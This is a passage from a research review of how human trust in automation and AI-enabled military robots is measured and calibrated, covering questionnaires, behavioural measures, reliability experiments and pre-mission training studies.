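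A twelve-statement trust scale takes too long to complete in the middle of a task. McGrath, Lack and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring trust in artificial intelligence*, tested the full scale and cut it to three statements, on confidence, reliability and trust. In four online studies, people read short descriptions of AI systems, such as a self-driving car, that performed well or badly or behaved with more or less integrity. Scores on both versions were higher for the better systems and predicted whether people said they would use them. However, nobody used the systems, and people who had just ticked "I can trust the AI assistant" may have wanted their next answer to be consistent. McGrath and colleagues also found that the trust and distrust items split into two groups, but warn that this may be a side effect of mixing positive and reverse-scored statements.

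Researchers often reword the statements in trust questionnaires to suit their own system. *Systematic Review of the Use and Modification* (2025) cautions that altering parts of a validated questionnaire can easily violate its validation. Replacing "the system" with "the drone" and dropping the statement about deception may improve the questions, but not all of the evidence collected for the original questionnaire will apply to the new version.

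### Questionnaires that separate competence from trust

Kristin Schaefer, a US Army researcher, wrote a scale to measure trust in robots. Respondents estimate what percentage of the time a robot will behave in a certain way or have a certain quality, and the average of their answers is a score out of 100. The full scale has 40 items. There is also a 14-item version, which Kohn and colleagues consider better suited to automation without a body. Schaefer meant people to answer both before and after working with the robot, which makes the scale convenient for studies of training.

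Unlike ratings on a seven-point scale, some answers given as percentages can be compared with the robot's record. If a squad leader expects the robot to succeed 90 percent of the time and it succeeds 70 percent of the time, he is overconfident by 20 percentage points. However, his estimate measures perceived competence rather than trust. The average over all 40 items can't be compared with the robot's record, since many of the qualities have no measured rate. The full set of items also takes too long to fill in during an exercise.

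Other questionnaires follow Mayer, Davis and Schoorman's account of trust. In 1999 Mayer and Davis published one with separate scores for ability, benevolence, integrity and trust itself, which researchers have since adapted to machines. A study of perceived competence needs separate scores so that the researcher can test whether ability ratings predict trust ratings without counting the same answers twice. But a soldier who has to rate the benevolence of a bomb-disposal robot may answer at random or rate the manufacturer instead. Malle and Ullman's 16-item scale lets people mark a question as not applicable, though two soldiers' averages may then be based on different questions.

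People asked to rate competence and trust separately may not judge them separately. Brewer, Baker and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluation of Human-Autonomy Team Trust for Weaponized Robotic Combat Vehicles*, had soldiers rate the competence, dependability and responsibility of their vehicles' camera systems, and their trust in them, from 0 to 100. In each of the four crew positions, average competence and average trust differed by less than four points, although individual ratings varied widely. Perhaps the soldiers' trust depended almost entirely on perceived competence. They may equally have formed one general impression and used it to answer all four questions. The ratings alone are not enough to distinguish these explanations, and the same problem affects any study that finds a strong correlation between competence and trust on a single form.

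### TOAST

The Trust of Automated Systems Test, or TOAST, comes from the Institute for Defense Analyses, a non-profit research organisation that advises the US government. Respondents rate nine statements from 1 to 7. Four are about their understanding of the system, such as whether they know its limitations. The other five are about its performance, such as whether it behaves consistently and helps them reach their goals.

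Measuring understanding and performance separately suits research on joint training, since practice should improve understanding even when it reveals that the system is poor. But combining the two makes the total score hard to interpret. Suppose a week of training raises a squad leader's average on the understanding items from 3 to 6 and lowers his average on the performance items from 5 to 4. His overall score rises from 4.1 to 4.9. Someone who saw only the total would report that training had increased his trust, although he now thinks the robot works less well.

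Porter and Fealing (2022), in *Predicting Trust in Automated Systems*, tested whether TOAST scores correspond to what people do. They recruited 294 people online to sort pictures of live cartridges and empty casings. An automated helper could do the sorting for them and was right either 90 or 60 percent of the time. As one would hope, scores fell among people who used the worse helper and held steady among those with the better one, at least when people chose case by case whether to use it.

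In the last stage, participants decided before each block of four pictures whether to sort by hand, and the penalty for a mistake varied from 1 to 100 points. Porter and Fealing calculated how strongly each person's choices depended on the penalty and found almost no correlation (−0.03) between this and the person's final TOAST score.

That result is a narrower warning than it first appears. Porter and Fealing compared the scores with how sensitive people were to the stakes, but someone who trusts the helper a great deal and someone who never uses it may both ignore the penalty. The stakes were also only points towards a 50-cent bonus. The average share of people who chose to sort by hand ranged from 56 to 69 percent across the penalties, so there was little variation for a questionnaire to predict.

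### A questionnaire for armed robots

None of these scales includes a question about friendly fire. In 2023 the US Department of Defense set up the Center for Calibrated Trust Measurement and Evaluation (CaTE) to develop ways of assuring that AI systems are trustworthy. As part of that work, an Army laboratory at Picatinny Arsenal in New Jersey is developing a questionnaire for AI-enabled weapons. Mezzacappa, Cheng and colleagues (2025) describe the first version in *Trust in AI and Autonomous Systems*. They wrote it with advice from experienced soldiers at West Point.

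Respondents compare the weapon with a "battle buddy", the fellow soldier they would otherwise depend on. The questions cover tasks where failure could get people killed, including staying concealed, giving covering fire, protecting a flank and avoiding friendly fire. Some answers are ratings from 1 to 5, others are true or false, and soldiers can explain their choices in writing. The comparison with a human is a good idea because a squad leader must often choose between sending the robot and sending a Marine, but it also makes his score depend on how good his Marines are.

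The laboratory collected data from 114 soldiers at six events, ranging from a tabletop wargame to live firing with an armed drone and a four-legged robot. At several of them, soldiers completed surveys before training, after training and again after using the system. For studying the effect of training, this timing matters more than the wording of the questions, because a single survey at the end of an exercise cannot separate that effect from the effects of what happened afterwards.

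Mezzacappa and colleagues conclude that the first version of the laboratory's questionnaire may not measure trust clearly. They looked for groups of related answers in data from 67 participants across three events. One group was about following the mission plan and functioning properly, one was about negligence or danger, and one compared the device with a soldier. A fourth contained positive questions about trust that ran in the opposite direction from the one expected. They partly blame confusing questions and "double-barreled" ones, which ask about two things at once. For example, a soldier who thinks a drone is accurate but dangerous has no good answer to a question about whether it is accurate and safe. The laboratory plans to revise the questionnaire, so scores from the first version are best used to evaluate the questions.

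### What operators do

Researchers can record behaviour without stopping the task or relying on the operator's memory. The most direct behavioural measure of trust is the operator's choice of control mode. An operator who hands the robot a job he could do himself accepts the risk that it will fail. But he is comparing the robot with himself, so he may hand over the job because he is a poor driver, as Lee's experiments on self-confidence suggest.

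Some studies treat overrides as a sign of distrust. An operator who takes control from the robot ten times in an hour probably has doubts about it. One who never does may still distrust it, because people dislike switching between manual and automatic control. An override can also be a response to something outside the system, such as a new order. Checking the robot's work is another sign of doubt, but people check less when it takes time. Some experimenters add a time penalty, such as 30 seconds per check. On a mission, the burden of checking changes from minute to minute, so an operator may check less because the street is busier, not because he trusts the robot more.

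Response time is an especially ambiguous measure of trust. Operators may hesitate before following a recommendation because they doubt it, but they may also react slowly when the automation fails because they trusted it so much that they stopped paying attention. Kohn and colleagues report mixed evidence that slow reactions to failures indicate high trust.

Eye trackers can count how often an operator looks at the system. Sato, Inman and colleagues (2023) combined three experiments in *A Meta-Analytic Approach to Investigating the Relationship Between Human-Automation Trust and Attention*, a study for NASA. People who reported more trust in the automation's performance looked at it less often. There was no such relationship for trust in its process or purpose, the other two grounds for trust in Lee and See's scheme. This is plausible because an operator watching a machine learns mostly how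 well it is performing and little about why it was built. The direction of cause is unclear. Trust may lead people to look less, or people who look less may miss faults and so keep trusting the machine.

Someone who rarely checks a robot's camera feed does not necessarily trust the robot. A squad leader may ignore the feed because he expects the robot to find everyone, or because two neighbouring units are calling him on the radio. In the second case, he might not look even if he thinks the robot is useless. How well he handles the calls can help distinguish the two. If he answers them all promptly but seldom looks at the feed, he may have chosen to leave the search to the robot. If he is also missing calls, he is probably overloaded.

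A better test is to change the workload while keeping the robot the same. If the leader's glances at the robot fall by half when radio traffic doubles, but his stated trust stays the same, workload explains the fall. Researchers who compare trained and untrained operators also need to account for workload, because training may make the whole job easier, and an operator with attention to spare might look at the robot more without trusting it any less.

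Performance on a second task is a flawed measure of trust because it also depends on the operator's skill and on which task the operator thinks is more important. The combined score of human and machine is a weaker measure still, because a skilled operator can do well while ignoring the machine. Kohn and colleagues accept the combined score as a stand-in for trust only in strictly controlled conditions where the system is always right and the operator can lose points only by disagreeing with it.

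### Crew talk and bodily signals

Soldiers in a crew talk constantly, so researchers can collect data by recording them instead of using questionnaires. Brewer and colleagues transcribed four gunnery runs by crews operating armed robotic vehicles and used software to count types of words. Perception words, such as "look" and "heard", made up about 6 to 8 percent of the talk in a typical run and about 4 percent in the lowest-scoring run, compared with 2.7 percent in ordinary language.

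These word counts may reflect how well a crew works together, but their link to trust is not yet established. Crews have to talk about what they see to find targets, whether or not they trust the vehicle, and four runs are very few. What crews say could be more useful than how much they say. A gunner who says "check that, it was wrong last time" reveals a belief about the system and the reason for it. However, someone has to read the transcripts to find such remarks, and crews who know they are being recorded may hold back.

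Physiological measures include heart rate, the skin's electrical conductance (which rises with sweating), eye movements and brain activity. They can track a person from second to second without interrupting them. *Toward Calibrating Trust in Autonomy* (Taylor, 2022) describes a virtual-reality testbed in which an aircraft flies a dogfight by itself while the pilot, who can take over at any time, has other tasks to do. The plan is to estimate trust during the fight from sensors on the pilot, takeovers and attention to the other tasks.

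Things other than trust can also change each of these signals. A pilot's heart beats faster when he doubts the software, but also when he is losing, and in a real aircraft the force of a hard turn would affect it too. Researchers would first have to measure each pilot's signals under stress while the software is behaving well. Combining signals helps only if they have different sources of error. Fear causes both a raised heart rate and sweating, so measuring sweat as well as heart rate adds little, but seeing the pilot take control from the software at the same moment adds a good deal.

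Ranes, Wilkins and colleagues (2024), in *Trust in Automation Measures for Aeromedical Settings*, reviewed ten years of work on all three kinds of measure. Scientists rated the quality of the research, and military pilots rated how suitable each measure was for their setting. Ranes and colleagues recommended 28 measures, recommended 23 more with caution and rejected six. These are judgements about what should work in operations, where they say the measures still need testing.

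### Higher trust and better calibration

All of these measures can show that trust or reliance went up. To find out whether that trust or reliance became better calibrated, a researcher also needs to know when the system was right. Suppose a system is right in 80 of 100 cases. Operator A accepts every output. Operator B accepts 72 right outputs and 8 wrong ones, and rejects 8 right outputs and 12 wrong ones. Operator C also accepts 80 outputs but picks them at random, so on average accepts 64 right outputs and 16 wrong ones.

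| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right outputs accepted | 80 | 72 | 64 |
| Wrong outputs accepted | 20 | 8 | 16 |
| Right outputs rejected | 0 | 8 | 16 |
| Wrong outputs rejected | 0 | 12 | 4 |
| Total accepted | 100 | 80 | 80 |
| Appropriate decisions | 80 | 84 | 68 |

A decision is appropriate if the operator accepts a right output or rejects a wrong one. Operator A relies on the system more than B does, but B makes appropriate decisions in 84 cases, compared with A's 80. C accepts outputs at a rate that exactly matches the system's reliability, as B does, yet makes the fewest appropriate decisions, so matching the overall rate is not enough. B does better because he can tell some of the wrong outputs from the right ones. He accepts 90 percent of the right outputs and only 40 percent of the wrong ones. Good joint training should teach operators to make this distinction.

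The count of appropriate decisions gives both kinds of error equal weight. B makes 12 fewer wrong acceptances than A but 8 more wrong rejections. A's policy is therefore better if wrongly rejecting an output does more than 1.5 times as much harm as wrongly accepting one. That could be true of a missile alarm, where ignoring a real missile is much worse than taking cover for nothing.

Suppose training turns A into B. His reliance falls from 100 percent to 80, and his score on a trust questionnaire will probably fall too, although he has become better at using the system. Training that turned B into A would raise both numbers and make his decisions worse. A rise in a trust score is therefore not evidence of better calibration. Wischnewski, Krämer and Müller surveyed experiments intended to improve calibration and found that the way researchers measured it often limited what they could conclude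 about the effects.

Taylor uses a stricter test, which comes from the work on adaptive trust calibration. An operator overtrusts a system if he believes it is better at the task than he is when it is really worse:

estimated reliability > own ability > actual reliability

On this definition, an operator overtrusts a robot when he thinks it does a job better than a person but it actually does it worse, and undertrusts it in the reverse case. Suppose a Marine finds 80 percent of hidden people and the robot finds 70 percent. A squad leader who thinks the robot finds 90 percent overtrusts it and will send the wrong searcher. If he thinks it finds 75 percent, he is still too optimistic, but he will send the Marine, so on this definition there is nothing to correct. The test is useful because it concerns errors that change a decision. But it requires measuring how well people do the job unaided,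 and it assumes that the operator knows how well they do it. A leader who wrongly thinks his Marines find 95 percent may make a bad choice even if he has judged the robot perfectly.

### Why answers and actions disagree

Kohn and colleagues report that questionnaire answers and behaviour both respond to changes in a system's reliability, but are only loosely correlated with each other. One reason is that risk and workload affect how people use a system, whatever they think of it. Even a good record of behaviour will include these influences, which a good questionnaire would exclude.

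Trust ratings and behavioural logs also often cover different things. A soldier who rates "the system" after a three-week exercise may be thinking of the day it broke down, while the log of his decisions covers every day. A more specific question would help, such as how far he would trust the robot to search a dark room with the door closed. Averaging the behavioural data can also hide changes in trust. An operator who accepts the first eight of ten outputs and rejects the last two has the same 80 percent acceptance rate as one who rejects the first two and accepts the rest, though the first seems to be losing trust and the second gaining it.

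Disagreement between trust ratings and behaviour can be informative if the researcher has recorded enough to explain it. If a leader's trust rating stays the same after training but he stops overriding the robot, he may have learned how to work with it, or a commander may have told him to leave it alone. To tell which, a researcher would need his ratings and decisions from the same points in the exercise, a record of the robot's errors, and an account of his other tasks and orders.

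## Experiments that vary how well the system performs

If competence produces trust, people should trust a robot that finds nine out of ten hidden people more than one that finds seven. Researchers have tested this by giving different groups systems of different reliability, or by making a system better or worse while people use it. On average, people trust better systems more. But in some experiments trust did not vary with reliability, and in one it fell while the system improved.

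### The pooled results

A meta-analysis averages the results of many studies. *A Meta-Analysis of Factors Affecting Trust in Human-Robot Interaction* (Hancock, Billings and colleagues, 2011) gathered 29 studies of trust in robots from 1996 to 2010. Ten had usable correlations between trust and some other factor, and eleven had usable experimental comparisons.

The average correlation was 0.26, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. A typical factor therefore accounts for about 7 percent of the variation in trust (the correlation squared). The average experimental effect was d = 0.71, meaning that two groups' average trust in the robot differed by 0.71 standard deviations (a measure of how much people within a group differ from each other). If trust scores follow a bell curve, the average person in the more trusting group has a higher score than 76 percent of the other group. This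 is a fairly large effect, but the groups still overlap a lot. If we picked one person at random from each group, the one from the less trusting group would have the higher score about 31 percent of the time.

These averages cover every factor researchers had tested, from the robot's error rate to the user's personality. For the robot's performance alone, the correlation was 0.34 and the experimental effect was again 0.71. The experimental figure comes from only two studies, although their results are similar. The correlation comes from five studies whose results vary widely, and chance differences between their samples explain only about 3 percent of that variation. Performance must therefore matter much more in some settings than in others, so 0.34 is a poor guide to how much it matters for any particular robot.

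Kristin Schaefer, who wrote the percentage scale for robots, and her colleagues extended the work to all kinds of automation in *A Meta-Analysis of Factors Influencing the Development of Trust in Automation* (2016). They measured effects in experiments with g, which is d with a small correction for sample size.

| Factor | Hancock and colleagues, correlation | Hancock and colleagues, d | Schaefer and colleagues, correlation | Schaefer and colleagues, g |
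|---|---|---|---|---|
| All factors | 0.26 | 0.71 | 0.34 | 0.48 |
| The robot or automation | 0.24 | 0.67 | 0.41 | 0.53 |
| Its performance | 0.34 | 0.71 | – | – |
| Its other attributes, such as appearance | 0.03 | 0.47 | – | – |
| The human | 0.09 | −0.02 | 0.16 | 0.49 |
| The environment | 0.11 | 0.47 | too few studies | too few studies |

In the 2011 results, nothing about the human seemed to affect trust, but the experimental figure came from only two studies. Neither was about training, so the result doesn't show that training soldiers is pointless. Hancock and colleagues list the amount of training and prior operational experience among the subjects that researchers had barely studied. Five years later, the experimental effect of human factors was nearly as large as that of the automation. According to *Designing a Trust Manipulation for Unmanned Aerial Systems*, a US Army report by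 Wilson, Long and colleagues, most of the human factors still had smaller effects. The exceptions were emotional factors, such as confidence in the automation and attitudes towards it, which are so close to trust that we would expect them to be related to it.

A 2020 update by Hancock and colleagues, summarised in *Extended Interviews with Stroke Patients Over a Long-Term Rehabilitation*, again found that the robot mattered more to trust than the human did, though people's satisfaction with working with the robot also mattered. *Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, a meta-analysis of 65 articles on chatbots, robots, automated vehicles and algorithms, found that the AI's reliability predicted trust. So did several factors unrelated to its performance, including human-like features, which a designer could add to a bad system as easily as to a good one.

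The robots in the first meta-analysis are now 16 to 30 years old, and all of these syntheses predate the AI agents of 2026, so the syntheses are better evidence that people respond to errors than of how much people would trust a current system.

### When a system gets better or worse

*Trust with increasing and decreasing reliability* (Rittenberg, Holland and colleagues, 2024) tracked people's trust in an automated aid over 300 trials. Participants pretended to be geologists judging soil samples from pictures of blue and orange squares, with 51 percent of the squares in each picture in one colour. In each trial, the aid named a colour, the picture appeared for 1.2 seconds, and the participant chose a colour. For 53 people, the aid was right half the time in the first 50 trials and improved by ten percentage points every 50 trials until it was perfect. For another 45, it started perfect and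 got worse at the same rate. Participants rated their trust after every ten trials.

Trust fell after a delay in the group whose aid was getting worse, and fell steadily in the group whose aid was improving. By the end, people in the second group trusted their now-perfect aid less than they had when it was no better than chance.

Rittenberg and colleagues then gave 49 new people an aid that was right 70 percent of the time at first and perfect from the fourth block of 50 trials. The group's trust rose until the fourth block and then levelled off. The researchers recommend that automation be about 70 percent reliable when people start to use it. That figure matches a threshold from earlier research, which *Decision-making efficiency with aided information* puts at 70 to 75 percent. An aid less reliable than that may leave people worse off than no aid. In the first block, however, the new group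 trusted its 70 percent aid less than the earlier group had trusted its 50 percent aid, so a good first impression cannot fully explain why trust later rose in one group and fell in the other.

Part of the explanation may be that nobody told the participants whether the aid was right. They could judge it only by whether it agreed with them. If a person is right with probability p, the aid is right with probability r, and their errors are independent, they agree with probability

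pr + (1 − p)(1 − r)

Suppose a person is right 70 percent of the time without help. He will agree with a coin-toss aid on 50 percent of trials and with a perfect aid on 70 percent, so he sees only a modest rise in agreement. If he overrates his own eyesight, he'll blame the perfect aid for the 30 percent of trials on which they disagree. Someone who is right 90 percent of the time would see agreement rise from 50 to 90 percent, which is much easier to notice. This fits another result from Rittenberg and colleagues, who found that trust followed reliability more closely when people were more confident in their own ability, assuming that the confident people really were better at the task.

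The same thing seems to happen with robots that assess threats. In *Trust in the Danger Zone*, trust averaged about 4 out of 5 when the robot's judgement matched the danger people could see, and about 2.5 when it didn't. This is sensible, but a squad leader needs the robot most when it detects something he can't see, which is also when he has the least reason to believe it.

Missing feedback does not seem to be the only reason trust fails to follow reliability. *The Influence of Performance Feedback on Trust and Self-Confidence* (2025) describes an experiment that gave people immediate feedback on their performance as the aid improved or declined. Their performance followed the aid's reliability, but their trust did not. The task had only two possible answers, so participants could work out from the feedback whether the aid had been right. They may not have kept count of how often it was,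 or they may have stuck with their first impression, since the aid's initial reliability did affect trust. *Difficulties in Perceiving and Understanding Robot Reliability Changes* (2024) gives some support to the idea that people are bad at keeping such a count. In its virtual-reality experiment, people's responses to changes in a robot's reliability departed from what probability theory would predict.

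People can nevertheless make better use of an aid without trusting it more. Holland, Perry and Neyedli (2024), in *Calibrating Trust, Reliance and Dependence in Variable-Reliability Automation*, repeated the soil task with 80 people, who now answered before they saw the aid's advice and could then change their minds. Trust stayed flat whether the aid improved or declined. But the share of disagreements in which people switched to the aid's answer tended to rise as the aid improved and fall as it declined. (The two trends differed from each other, though neither was statistically significant alone.)

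Participants could give way to a more accurate aid more often without learning anything about it. A perfect aid disagrees with a person only when the person is wrong, while an aid that answers by coin toss is equally likely to disagree whether the person is right or wrong. If people feel less sure of their wrong answers, they will give way to the perfect aid more often when it disagrees with them, even if they think both aids are equally good. The rate at which soldiers accept a robot's advice could therefore look well calibrated to the robot's reliability even if the soldiers have no idea how reliable it is.

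### Drone operators and aviators

The Army's own experiments are closer to military work than colour judgements by students and online workers. In one, Wilson and colleagues recruited 22 trained drone operators for a one-hour mission in the simulator the Army uses for its Shadow and Gray Eagle drones. The operators had to search for an important target while also verifying alerts about enemy armoured vehicles. The alerts were right 90 percent of the time for half the operators and 70 percent of the time for the other half.

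The groups' scores did not differ significantly on either of two trust questionnaires, one of which was Jian and colleagues' list of twelve statements. Wilson and colleagues had expected an effect of about 1.0 standard deviation but found less than 0.2.

This is weaker evidence against an effect than it sounds, because the experiment was small. The pandemic had cut recruitment below the planned 34, and with eleven people in each group, an experiment has only about a one-in-three chance of detecting an effect of 0.71, the average that Hancock and colleagues found. The operators seemed to notice the difference in quality. Those with the better system agreed more strongly that it "analyzes problems consistently" and that, when uncertain, they would believe it rather than themselves. So perceived competence may have risen while overall trust did not. But these were single statements, and if researchers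 compare enough of them, some will differ by chance.

Fatigue may also have affected trust. The operators came in the evening, after a duty day of 12 hours or more. The gap in trust between the good and bad systems was about twelve times as large among the most tired operators as among the least tired. But dividing 22 people by accuracy and three levels of fatigue leaves fewer than four in each group on average, so this result is little more than a reason to run another experiment.

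In *The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks*, Ranes, Vogl and Atchley (2025) measured how much seventeen Army aviators used automation. The aviators did four tasks at once in a computer simulation and could hand any of them to automation, which was 70 percent reliable in some five-minute trials and 90 percent reliable in others. They used it about equally in both, and their answers on the trust questionnaires did not predict how much they used it.

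Aviators more often handed over tasks that needed constant attention to the automation. Out of 68 opportunities for each task (17 aviators in four trials), they chose to hand over resource management 59 times and target tracking 51 times, but communications only 25 times and system monitoring 24 times. They were also more likely to accept a prompt to use the automation when they reported a higher workload.

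Five minutes is also a short time to tell an aid that is right 70 percent of the time from one that is right 90 percent of the time. Suppose an aid gives ten answers, each right or wrong independently of the others. The 90 percent aid will make two or more mistakes about 26 percent of the time, and the 70 percent aid will make no more than one about 15 percent of the time. Many attentive people would therefore misjudge which aid they had. A squad that sees the robot search ten rooms in an exercise has the same problem.

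### Easy mistakes and the operator's own skill

Two equally reliable systems can also seem very different in competence. Wilson and colleagues cite a suggestion by the psychologists Poornima Madhavan and Douglas Wiegmann that operators trust an aid less when it fails at tasks they find easy. In their experiments, people searched for targets with an aid that missed either easy ones or hard ones. People whose aid missed easy targets trusted it less and disagreed with it more often on the hard targets, where they most needed help.

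It is natural to infer from a failure at an easy task that harder ones will fail too, but this is less reliable for machines than for people, because tasks that are easy for people can be hard for machines. If a Marine walked past a man standing in the middle of a room, nobody would trust him to find one under the floorboards. But a heat-sensing robot may find a man in a pitch-dark cellar and then miss one lying in plain view under a foil blanket. The squad leader would then have good reason to trust it less with foil blankets, but not to stop sending it into cellars.

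*Transparent systems, opaque results* found that people followed an aid less on harder trials, although difficulty should also make people more willing to accept help, because their own chance of being right falls. They seemed to respond more to the aid's rising error rate than to their own difficulties. A squad leader who reasoned this way would distrust the robot in smoke because smoke blinds its camera, without considering that his Marines can't see through the smoke either.

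Lee and Moray argued in 1994 that operators weigh their trust in a machine against their confidence in themselves, which would mean that skilled operators rely on it less. In experiments by Rittenberg and colleagues, confident people adjusted their trust more to the aid's reliability, which suggests that self-confidence has a second effect. They also cite work by Williams and colleagues, in which trust predicted the use of automation better when people were confident. Both effects can occur together. A Marine who has searched a hundred buildings needs the robot less, but he can also tell when it has done a bad job. A new recruit who cannot search a building properly has little basis for judging the robot and may use it regardless.

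### Whether people judge robots more harshly

People may also hold robots to a higher standard than they hold other people. *Automation Biases in Human-Robot Trust Interactions* (Alarcon, 2021) describes a lending game that Gene Alarcon of the US Air Force Research Laboratory used to test this. The participant played a banker and lent between $1 and $7 a round to a "runner", who collected boxes in a virtual maze and then sent money back. Some participants believed the runner was a person, and others believed it was a robot. The researchers had recorded every run beforehand, so the two partners behaved identically.

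The runner performed well for two rounds, let the banker down in the third and fourth, and performed well again in the fifth. In each bad round the banker got back half the loan, but the apparent reason varied by condition. In the ability condition, the runner bumped into buildings and wandered into areas with no boxes. In the integrity condition, it collected plenty of boxes but broke its promise about how much to return. In the benevolence condition, it went for red boxes, which paid only the runner. Because the banker's loss was the same in every condition, any difference in trust must come from the reason for the loss.

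When the game used only human partners, incompetence lowered both ratings of the partner and the amounts people lent more than dishonesty or selfishness did. Competence may therefore be especially important to trust even between people, at least when money depends on performance in a maze.

The results for robots are mixed. In the laboratory, the robot's ratings fell further than the human's after the ability and benevolence failures, but not after the integrity failure. In an online study with the same failures, the human's ratings fell further than the robot's after the ability failure. An earlier study, in which the partner returned too little for no visible reason, found no significant difference. According to the report's summary, people "do hold biases against robot partners", which fits the laboratory study but not the online one.

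Even in the laboratory study, people cut their lending to humans and robots by similar amounts. Alarcon cites an experiment by Xie and colleagues with the same pattern. Participants worked on simulated drone missions with a supposed human and a supposed robot, both run by the same software. They reported more trust in the human but treated the two alike. If people complain more about the robot but use it just as much, their harsher judgement may not harm a unit.

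Where people do judge machines more harshly, one explanation is that they expect machines to be perfect. A questionnaire on this expectation includes the statement "If an automated system makes an error, then it is broken." In the online study, people with this all-or-nothing view saw the robot as less benevolent after it let them down. *Decision-making efficiency with aided information* gives the same expectation as one reason people often underestimate the reliability of imperfect automation. Someone who expects 100 percent reliability and gets 90 may remember only the failures. But high expectations can also increase trust at first. In work by de Visser and colleagues that Alarcon describes, people initially trusted a computer's advice more than advice from a human or a human-like character, then lost trust in the computer faster as its reliability fell.

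### One unreliable drone among four

A pilot who commands several drones has to decide whether a mistake by one is a reason to doubt the others. In a 2009 experiment by Keller and Rice, errors by unreliable parts of a system also lowered people's trust in the reliable parts. Researchers call this the pull-down effect, or contagion.

Joseph Lyons of the Air Force Research Laboratory, with Mator, Orr, Alarcon and Barrera, looked for the effect among fighter pilots in *Is the Pull-Down Effect Overstated?* Dolan's *Study on fighter pilots and drone swarms* (2024) reports that thirteen experienced pilots flew six missions in a realistic cockpit simulator, each with four drones, and that one drone made an error in four of the missions. According to Mator and Piper's *The contagion effect of trust in multi-UAV systems*, the drone lagged behind the formation for a while and then corrected itself.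 If the pilot didn't report the problem within 20 seconds, a controller pointed it out over the headset. At the end of each mission, the pilot picked one drone to strike an important target.

The faulty drone increased the pilots' mental workload but did not significantly lower their trust in the other three drones. The researchers also tried to make the drones easier to tell apart by calling some "Snake" and others "Lion" and suggesting they had different capabilities, but this made no detectable difference.

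The study can't show that experience protects pilots from the pull-down effect, because it had no inexperienced pilots for comparison. Earlier evidence for the effect came from students, but they did different tasks in a laboratory. The drone's error was also mild, since it briefly fell behind and then caught up, and a worse error might have spread more doubt. With thirteen pilots, the study could easily have missed a modest pull-down effect. Lyons told Dolan that others need to replicate the result. A better test of experience would put novices and veterans through the same missions.

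Pilots also shouldn't necessarily keep their trust in the other three drones. If the cause was a software bug that all four share, rather than a damaged engine, a pull-down effect would be good calibration. The pilot needs to know the cause of the error, which he can't learn by counting each drone's mistakes.

### Why very reliable systems get less scrutiny

So far, more competent systems have seemed better to work with, provided that people notice their competence. But *Making Automation Work* describes an automation paradox, in which operators tend to pay less attention and leave everything to the system as it becomes more reliable. Accidents become rarer, but failures can be more severe.

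Making a system more reliable can fail to reduce mistakes if people then check it less. Suppose a robot's search reports are right 90 percent of the time, and the squad leader checks all of them and catches nine errors in ten. Out of 100 reports, ten are wrong and he misses one. He then gets a robot that is right 99 percent of the time, and he stops checking. One report in 100 is wrong, and he misses it. He has saved a lot of work, but his squad acts on as many wrong reports as before. If the new robot were right only 98 percent of the time, the squad would act on twice as many.

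He may have good reason to stop checking the new robot's reports. Suppose a check takes one minute and a missed error wastes 30 minutes. Checking the old robot saves an average of 2.7 minutes per report, well over the minute it takes, but checking the new one saves only about 16 seconds. He should therefore stop if errors only waste time. If errors kill people, he should probably keep checking, though that will be hard after dozens of checks that find nothing.

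The larger danger comes when conditions change. If dust in the next village lowers the new robot's reliability to 90 percent, a leader who no longer checks its reports will miss ten bad ones in 100, compared with one in 100 with the old robot. He also won't notice the drop in reliability, because he would have discovered it by checking.

People become attentive again when a system fails. Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey had people supervise a simulated process with an aid that diagnosed faults, and varied how long the aid worked correctly before it failed. Failures affected trust, complacency and automation bias more than correct advice did. But people rarely see a very reliable system fail. Over 50 practice runs, almost every squad leader will see a failure if the robot is right 90 percent of the time, but if it is right 99 percent of the time, about 60 percent of them won't see one unless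 their trainers arrange it.

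## Experiments that vary the training given before the mission

Trainers could prepare a squad leader for a robot's failures by staging one in practice, warning him that failures happen, or giving him a manual that explains them. Researchers have compared these and other kinds of preparation in laboratory experiments, mostly on university campuses, where participants rarely practiced with the machine for more than about an hour. Preparation often changed how people used a system without making them better at the task. Some kinds also raised trust for reasons largely unrelated to how well the system worked.

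### Staged failures

In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey (2008) tested whether seeing failures during practice works better than hearing a warning about them. Twenty-four engineering students supervised a spacecraft's simulated life-support system. An automated aid raised an alarm when something broke, diagnosed the fault and recommended a repair. The students had already practised finding and managing faults by hand, so they could do the job without the aid.

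All the students were told that the aid might fail and that they should cross-check it. During practice, the aid caught all ten faults for half of them. For the other half, it missed two of the ten, and the experimenter went over the results with them to make sure they noticed.

In the 100-minute test that followed, the aid dealt correctly with nine faults and gave no alarm for the tenth. Of the students who had only heard the warning, 80 percent (about eight of ten) missed that fault, compared with 18 percent (about two of eleven) of those who had seen the aid fail during practice. The groups were small, but chance would rarely produce such a large gap. The students who had seen failures also checked the system's readings more often when there was no alarm, about 19 times a minute compared with 14.

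The gap had almost disappeared by the next missed alarm, three faults later, when 22 percent of the warned students and 18 percent of the others missed the fault. The warned students had learned from a single failure what the others learned in practice. Learning this way does little harm in a simulator, but on a mission a squad leader may lose a Marine to the first person the robot fails to detect.

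The students' learning was also narrow. For the last fault, the aid raised the alarm but gave a wrong diagnosis, and 74 percent of the students followed it, with almost no difference between the groups. Practice with missed alarms had not made them check diagnoses more carefully. Bahner and colleagues cite an earlier experiment by Manzey, Bahner and Hueper with the opposite pattern, in which students who saw false diagnoses in practice checked later diagnoses more thoroughly but were no more watchful when there was no alarm. A squad leader who has seen the robot miss people may therefore learn to doubt it when it reports an empty room but still believe it when it mistakes a farmer for a gunman, so his trainers would need to stage both kinds of failure.

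About a fifth of the students who followed the wrong diagnosis had looked up every reading they needed to prove it wrong, so more checking would not have prevented all of these errors.

The review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* is more pessimistic, concluding that practice alone does not overcome complacency and that training cannot prevent automation bias. The spacecraft experiment supports the second conclusion if "prevent" means eliminate, since nearly one in five of the better-prepared students still missed each silent failure. But their preparation cut the error rate at the first failure from 80 to 18 percent, which is well worth an hour's training.

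### Warning a team about its pilot

The spacecraft experiment recorded people's behavior but not whether they trusted the aid. *The Impact of Training on Human–Autonomy Team Communications and Trust Calibration* (Johnson, Demir and colleagues, 2021) measured both. Sixty participants worked in 30 pairs, each with a pilot, to fly a simulated drone and photograph targets on the ground. One participant planned the route and the other took the photographs. They believed the pilot was a computer program with limited language skills, but it was an accomplice of the researchers following a script in another room, a setup known as a Wizard of Oz study.

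Every team went through a 30-minute slideshow and a 40-minute practice mission, which came in three versions. Ten teams received only basic training.

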